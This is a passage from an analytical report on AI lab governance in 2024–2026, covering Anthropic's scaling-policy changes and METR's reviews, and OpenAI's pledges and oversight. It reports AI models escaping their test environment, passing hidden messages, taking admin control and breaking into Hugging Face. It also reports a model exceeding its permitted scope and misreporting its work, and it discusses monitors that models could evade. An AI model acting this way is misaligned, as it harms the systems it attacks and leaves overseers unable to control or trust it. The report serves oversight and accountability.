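Both known holders of the post have been co-founders with other senior jobs. Sam McCandlish held it first, while he was chief technology officer, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. A co-founder understands the models and is harder to push aside than a hired compliance manager, but also owns a large stake in the company. A chief science officer in the post also has to judge the risks of research he helps direct. The European Code of Practice separates monitoring risk from running research, so Anthropic would need someone other than Kaplan as its monitoring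 executive under the code.

### Reporting a breach, and admitting one

Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all such reports. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, which seem more important. Directors would still learn of them in the quarterly update, but perhaps three months late and from management.

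Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model), raised such concerns in a resignation letter in September 2026. The letter drew more than 100 million views, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the city council had asked him to testify on 5 October. As reported, Coxon's warning was about the race to build AI that people may be unable to control, so it adds little on who decides what at Anthropic.

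The company has admitted several breaches itself. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of the policy, Anthropic listed four:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
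- In one area, the tests were not designed to leave the safety margin that the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of the four breaches had made its models much more dangerous, which is easy to believe. But it responded to two of them by loosening the rules. It extended the three-month deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It had a decent argument for each change. Anthropic said that the short deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody yet knew how to measure the margin with confidence. Still, an employee who watched this happen would have learned that the company might soon drop a requirement it had missed.

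The lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 sound more serious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. These were failures of practice and did not necessarily break the policy, but the policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, which makes such lapses harder to keep quiet.

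### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards it had not used before. Anthropic had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was such a model, but for the first time it could not rule this out. In one test, people with the model's help did about two and a half times as well at planning how to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic called the new safeguards precautionary, and released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them on the same day.

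The policy made this caution fairly easy. Since October 2024 it had required "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold. Staff who wanted to launch with the ordinary safeguards had to show that these were enough, and a doubtful result counted against them. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o update a month earlier would launch unless its testers could make a case against it.

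Under the rules then in force, the decision belonged to Amodei and Kaplan. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that either wanted to launch without the safeguards. The case is good evidence that a rule about the burden of proof can produce caution, but weaker evidence that the officer or the policy could have stopped a chief executive who disagreed.

Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers for help with such weapons. In a research paper that January, it had reported that a version of these filters raised computing use by about 24% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the figures for the version it launched may differ. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic does not seem to have delayed the launch, partly because it had been preparing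 and had published its plans for Level 3 seven months earlier. The decision would have been much harder if the safeguards had been half built and a rival had been about to launch.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made Level 3 easier to meet. The previous version of the policy required security against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required it against any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for getting past the filters than from theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier, when it had no launch to prepare for and would have been more convincing.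 Outsiders cannot tell whether Opus 4 would have met the standard without the change.

### The promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it wrote that its system implicitly required the company to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In October 2024 it restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

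Under version 2.2, if a model needed Level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. A footnote already contained an exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to regulate.

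Version 3.0 replaced all this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or have helped to double the pace of AI progress. These promises also depend on its competitors.

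| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Reduce the risk to acceptable levels, or stop | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | The same | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | The same, unless Anthropic used the footnote | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

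The last row describes the close race that many people in the field expect. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, which it says it will grade itself against but which are "not hard commitments". The roadmap has had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met, about three months early, its goal of finding ways round its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. But this goal did not require Anthropic to hold back a model. A commitment to pause would, and a soft target seems least suitable for that kind of commitment.

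Under the policy's rules, Amodei and the officer had to propose the rewrite, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Trust, which had no vote. The policy's changelog does not record how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In an invented example, three developers each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the added risk falls from six points to four. If the other two take over its customers and staff and now add three points each, the total is still six. Anthropic's argument depends on the second case being closer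 to the truth, which the company has not shown. Its more practical reason was that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

The obvious objection is that every developer can make the same argument. If each waits for the others to be careful, nobody pauses, and each can truthfully say that pausing alone would have achieved little. A company that kept its promise might also have made it easier for governments to demand the same of its rivals.

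Critics could also point to the timing. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later it dropped the system in which crossing that threshold would have triggered fixed requirements. The difficulty may have convinced Anthropic that the thresholds were badly designed. But a promise to stop demands very little of a company while the danger is remote, and Anthropic withdrew its promise at about the time when keeping it might have become difficult.

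Version 3.0 also took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. The timing is poor evidence of a connection, because a complete rewrite takes much longer than a day and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

### Why the power to amend matters

A leader who wants to do something that a rule forbids has three choices, which are to comply, to break the rule, or to change it first. Suppose that going ahead is worth 10 to the leader, and that breaking the rule would cost 18 in lost trust, as in the earlier example of a chief executive who cares about the future. The rule looks safe. But if changing it costs only 6 in awkward meetings and bad press, the leader will change it and go ahead. In general, the rule holds only if

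gain < the smaller of (cost of breaking it, cost of changing it).

Raising the penalty for a breach from 18 to 100 makes no difference here. California's law has this limitation because it penalises breaches but leaves companies free to rewrite their frameworks. When a company cannot change a rule, such as a statute or a condition imposed by an attorney general, its leader must either follow the rule or break it.

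Anthropic's rule for amendments is stricter than California's because the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It is also stricter than OpenAI's because the board has to approve the change, so it matters who elects the board.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out the position in early October. The board had seven seats, of which the Trust elected four, but one of the Trust's seats was vacant. The chief executive breaks ties. If the Trust's three directors had opposed an amendment and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have carried it with his casting vote. Directors do not always vote with whoever elected them, but the Trust's majority existed only on paper until it filled the seat.

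The structure is due to change when Anthropic sells shares to the public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the seven founders would together control 50.1% of the shareholder vote and elect three directors, while the Trust would still elect a majority of the board. When the Trust picks one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

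The employees' vote may protect Anthropic from a badly judged appointment. It also gives shareholders a say, whereas the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have expertise in other fields, and include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees will need outside experts to tell them when an amendment is dangerous.

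A policy that nobody could amend would also cause problems. Anthropic would still be rushing its tests every three months, and if pausing alone would make the world less safe, a rule that forced it to do so would do harm. Some amendments have also tightened the policy, including the one in April 2026 that let the Trust request outside reviews. Anthropic could keep most of this flexibility by continuing to tighten the policy as it does now, but loosening it only with the Trust's consent and after a delay of, say, three months. That delay would have prevented it from changing the security standard eight days before a launch that relied on the change.

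### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering its models up to 15 July, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it was wrong.

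METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

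That agreement is less reassuring than it first appears. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm unnoticed, the argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic is trying to build more capable models as fast as it can. Safety would then depend more on the safeguards, and METR had specific doubts about one of them. Anthropic monitors what its models do inside the company, partly with software that checks their activity after the fact. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers had therefore seen too favourable a picture, although at least 200 employees are supposed to receive the full version.

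The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. The review also came out three months after the date the report covered, so it could not have affected the decisions to use those models. Amodei and the officer would have kept control of those decisions even if the review had been entirely negative.

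METR has since gained better access, after Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that six METR staff had received almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last point is the strongest, because embedded evaluators can learn much more than the public but are there by Anthropic's permission and cannot stop a launch.

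Outside reviewers can still embarrass the company. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much greater access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised its main threshold for such research a week before the date its report covered. The new wording made clear that a steady overall pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if only AI kept it from slowing.

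Two weeks after METR's review, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. If Anthropic concludes that a model is "highly capable", its promises to delay could apply for the first time. Under the policy, Anthropic itself would then judge how close its rivals were and how good their safeguards were.

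## OpenAI in 2026: warnings before a security incident and a cancelled release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Employees had warned executives about how OpenAI monitored its tests, and staff had since noticed several signs of trouble, but the tests continued. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its behaviour in tests.

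### The emails

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

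The Times saw the messages, so the warning is well established. The claim that nothing changed relies on the accounts of the two employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. He also conceded that the company needed to improve faster, and he does not seem to have disputed the exchange.

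The executives answered the warning and gave a reason for going ahead, so the headline's word "ignored" isn't quite right. If they had the authority to set the terms of testing, their decision was close to an override, although the two employees may have had no formal role as reviewers. The executives' reason recalls the launch of GPT-4o, when a fixed date limited the time for testing. This time the schedule also seems to have limited how closely OpenAI watched the tests.

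In the executives' defence, a company of OpenAI's size must receive many warnings, most of which do not precede a disaster, and the emails, as reported, did not predict that a model would break out. Fast testing also isn't reckless in itself, since tests are how a company learns that a model is dangerous. But better monitoring need not have delayed the tests for long. Before the incident, OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used this on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that went wrong.

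### Four decisions to carry on

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, a technical report and a blog post titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together with the Times report, they show four points at which somebody could have slowed or stopped the tests. The agents in the table are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

| When | Who | What they knew | What followed |
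|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Top executives | Two employees thought the monitoring inadequate | Testing kept to the release schedule |
| Late May | An internal team | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp what this meant |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Agents in a cybersecurity test were probing the internal network | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
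| 5–7 July | Security staff | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff closed the known holes and the tests resumed |

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. Two days earlier, responders had found that models under test had taken control of part of the company's systems. They treated this mainly as a security fault to repair, not as a reason to question whether the models were safe to test. The agents had internet access again by 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July.

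Each group may have acted reasonably on what it knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of such tests end in a serious break-out, and that each separate warning sign multiplies the odds by five. Someone who knows of one sign would put the chance at about 9%, and someone who knows of two at about 34%. If a break-out is five times as bad as stopping the test, stopping is worthwhile once the chance passes 20%. The test would therefore continue if two people each knew of a different sign, but someone who knew of both would stop it. If a tight release schedule made stopping twice as bad, the threshold would rise to 40%, and even the person who knew of both signs would let the test run.

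No published account shows that the schedule influenced the on-call staff on 27 June. But anyone who had heard about the executives' reply to the emails would have had a fair idea of how the company would respond to a request to stop.

OpenAI has been only moderately frank about this. It writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post it writes "should have". It did not connect its models with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the worst of it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that three days before making the connection, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

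### Who was in charge of the tests

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved. That does not establish that either man approved these tests or saw the warnings. OpenAI's own accounts refer to teams, responders and "leaders" without naming them. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI had asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they did not supply the missing information either.

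In its plan of action, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", including who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. This suggests that not everyone knew in June who held these rights, which looks like a case of fragmented decision rights. It is unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test on their own authority or could only have advised someone else to stop it.

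Other companies also had gaps in oversight, though OpenAI may have been worse at watching its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Why a release review did not apply

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. A committee that decides whether to release models to the public has no reason to meet about a prototype that will stay inside the company.

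The Safety Advisory Group's review would have come too late even for a model being prepared for public release. The group assesses test results after staff have run the tests, and in this case running the test was the dangerous activity.

OpenAI's framework covers some internal work, and its halt rule for models at the Critical level applies before any release. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported in July that outside experts thought the models might have reached that level. But a company finds out whether a model is Critical largely by running tests of this kind, so a rule that takes effect only after that finding cannot make the tests safe.

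The rule worked better when OpenAI applied it on suspicion. In August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming Astra model was Critical, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

During the July tests, OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. It had good reason to, because filters that block hacking would hide how much hacking a model can do. But when OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure, it found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. In this respect, the models were much more dangerous before release than they would have been in ChatGPT, while release reviews are based on the assumption that a model becomes more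 dangerous when it reaches the public.

The need to measure a model's full ability does not explain the missing monitors, because an alarm that only alerts staff should not change the test result, unlike a filter that blocks actions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

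### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during testing or trial-and-error training. Because the requirement is based on capability, it also covers models that nobody plans to sell, which closes much of the gap.

OpenAI has also changed its response to the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty would be a reason to pause, much as it was a reason for stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 at Anthropic. OpenAI is also building software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

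The weak point is control over restarting a test after responders have stopped it. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but in August it did not name the person or post. Responders may be able to stop a test, but this will achieve little if an executive with a launch deadline can restart it the next morning. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the changes, but the group's advice and the committee's oversight do not mean that a restart needs the consent of either body.

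### The cancelled release

On 28 September 2026, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due the following month in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the release because GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope it had permission for, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a supervisor who gets a false report may not discover that the model has exceeded its permission.

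OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain added that the company wanted to be safe when developing models internally as well as when shipping them to users. This is a sensible lesson to draw from July.

The decision also kept a promise OpenAI made after the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, to treat deception as a ground for blocking a launch. This appears to be the first publicly known launch it has blocked on that ground. But it is hard to say how strict the standard was. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, had made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a new model only has to do as well as the last one, a successor to GPT-6 Astra could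 have passed and still been worrying.

OpenAI gave up a good deal commercially by cancelling the release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. That is also the kind of work in which a model that exceeds its instructions can do the most harm. The news broke the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to go public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August, when OpenAI paused some of its model work and Anthropic insisted that it did not need to.

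OpenAI lost a launch and some months of advantage, and there seems to be no public estimate of the lost revenue. It still had new products to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so most of its investment in the model was still useful.

### Why OpenAI cancelled it

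OpenAI does not seem to have said who decided to cancel the release. Under the 2025 version of the framework, Altman or his delegate would have decided, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Jain explained the cancellation in public, which suggests that her team's results mattered a great deal, but not that she could have insisted on cancelling.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's review now binds its leaders, because there is no report that Altman or any other leader wanted to release the model and had to give way. OpenAI cancelled a valuable launch after bad results came in, which is what a binding review would produce. The board's committee can halt a release, but nothing suggests that it used this power or threatened to.

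A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI cancelled the release because of outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August over the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The Times counted more than ten incidents in which OpenAI's systems, without instructions, had tried to break into organisations or misbehaved in other ways. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and it had done something similar, OpenAI would have had to explain to prosecutors and prospective shareholders why it released a model that had failed the company's own tests.

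But much of this pressure already existed on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, so pressure alone doesn't explain why OpenAI released one model and cancelled the other. The clearest known difference between the two models is that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on the two evaluations.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's leaders chose caution and were free to do otherwise. They had clear test results, other new models to sell, and unusually good reasons to fear another incident. Altman had written in August that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that models' abilities were advancing faster than safety work. He and his colleagues deserve credit for doing so at some sacrifice. They might decide differently if the test results were more ambiguous, or if a rival had just overtaken them.

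OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether the leadership agreed immediately. Evidence that the safety staff won an argument would be more reassuring than evidence that everyone agreed.

### Whether OpenAI should be the one to decide

Jackson, writing in the newsletter Transformer, thinks OpenAI made the right decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Jackson points out that the company had repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently did not tell officials for weeks that its agents had gained access to Australian government medical data. Jackson also argues that any developer, whatever its record, has a reason to release early, because whoever has the best model on the market profits from it, and a developer that responsibly delays gives its competitors a chance to get ahead.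 Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Anthropic cited the same difficulty when it dropped its promise to pause, but Jackson draws a different conclusion. If waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage, an outside body that makes all of them wait would remove that disadvantage. It would also provide an approver whom a chief executive cannot dismiss.

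A government review would need expert testers and early access, and it might be slow. Britain's institute has shown that a public body can do the testing, but the findings Jackson cites came out 25 days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. A government that could only approve or refuse public releases would also have had no say over the research prototype in July. Jackson recognises part of this problem, noting that the public has to take OpenAI's word that it will work on the cancelled model's successors without further breaches.

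### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

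Employees with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

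Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but they do not show what share of the staff agrees with them. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources' anonymity is understandable. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that, by early October, three dismissed employees were saying OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

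Anthropic's reply seems right, and the Hugging Face incident is the best evidence for it. Keeping a model internal protects the public from users who would misuse it, but does much less to protect against a model that escapes its test environment. It also means there is no launch, and most reviews are built around a launch. Customers, journalists and outside testers can examine a released model, but may never hear of an internal one.

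Companies would also have strong reasons to keep using such models. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A model that can do this is very valuable to its owner even if customers never use it, so cancelling a release would no longer mean giving up most of the benefit.

It therefore matters who approves internal deployment, but the available information is limited. At Anthropic, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At OpenAI, Altman or his delegate decides, but only for whatever internal work the framework covers. OpenAI's published rules don't specify who decides on everything else, though the staff's account suggests it is Brockman and Stuckey. California's law does not fill this gap.

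A company could require approval before any model above a set level of ability gets tools or access to shared systems, even for a test. The approver should have no responsibility for the launch schedule. On-call staff could stop a test at any time, but only the approver could restart it. This would slow some research, and most of the delays would turn out to have been unnecessary. Under this rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain on 7 July 2026 why it was safe to resume testing two days after the discovery that agents had taken control of an internal service.

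## Two public promises at OpenAI: computing power and outside auditors

A chief executive can make a public promise that many other people then have to keep. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to safety research, and in September 2026 Sam Altman said the company would let independent evaluators work inside it. A release can depend on one decision, but keeping promises like these takes many smaller ones, such as who gets which processors this month or whether a visitor may read a particular file, and the people who make them may never have agreed to the promise.

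### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI made the computing pledge when it launched its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The team aimed to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it was starting the team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Elsewhere in the announcement, it wrote that the 20% would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its main research bet and expected many other teams to contribute.

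The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power. The difference is large if that computing power keeps growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years. A fifth of everything used would be 300 units, but the pledge as worded would be only 20, or about 1.3% of the 1,500 used. OpenAI does not seem to have published how much it had secured, so outsiders could not work out how much it had promised.

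The pledge also set no schedule within the four years. OpenAI could give the research very little computing power for three years, make up the difference in the fourth, and still keep to the wording. The four years run until July 2027, so the pledge is not yet fully due.

### What the team received

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that its total never came close to 20%. These people were anonymous, but Leike likewise wrote when he resigned that month that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever resigned the same month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

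Some of the remaining researchers moved to other teams where they could do similar work, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had spoken out about the test in India. He told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI, only about 16 were left by August 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record.

That summer a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was doing so, and that the pledge "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman made the same point on X.

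OpenAI was right that the 20% did not belong to one team, because the announcement had mentioned contributions from many teams. But in its reply, OpenAI also widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. It could then count the filters that stop ChatGPT from writing malware toward the 20%, which are useful but not what it had announced. It also changed the four years to "a multi-year period" and gave no figures.

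Fixing a research team's share of computing power years in advance could waste scarce processors, because a reserved block could sit idle if the researchers had no experiments ready. However, Fortune's sources described requests for computing power being refused, not processors sitting idle.

Sutskever and Leike were responsible for the research but had no right to the processors it needed. They had to ask leaders who also needed those processors to run products and train new models. Sutskever had also been a director, but after he helped dismiss Altman, he was in a poor position to press their request. The computing power was on loan, much like authority in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's account, because the leaders could withhold it and the researchers had nobody to appeal to. After OpenAI dissolved the team, it was unclear who could ask for the rest of the promised computing power.

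### "We will do the same"

OpenAI's second promise, on outside auditors, followed one by its rival Anthropic. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic's offices. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, access badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures, and that they could publish their key findings without editorial control by the company.

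Altman answered on X on 12 September. He said that committing to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" was a great idea, that "we will do the same", and that OpenAI would have more to share soon (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He did not name an evaluator, a date or anyone responsible for carrying out the promise. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, treated the post as a commitment by OpenAI to match Anthropic's. That is the natural reading of "the same", but it made Altman's promise depend on the details of Anthropic's plan. Altman also did not say how long the access would last. Three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed described it as "ongoing".

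OpenAI had given outsiders narrower access that summer. It let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident, but only those covering 7 to 13 July, so they could not review the earlier warnings from staff. Huo notes that the investigators called their work "brief". They were reviewing one past event within limits set by OpenAI, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could ask about the next test before anything went wrong.

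Evaluators and the company soon proposed different versions of the promise. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter signed by dozens of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as a company's own assessors, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). They also wanted evaluators to be able to reach the board, publish their results and be safe from retaliation.

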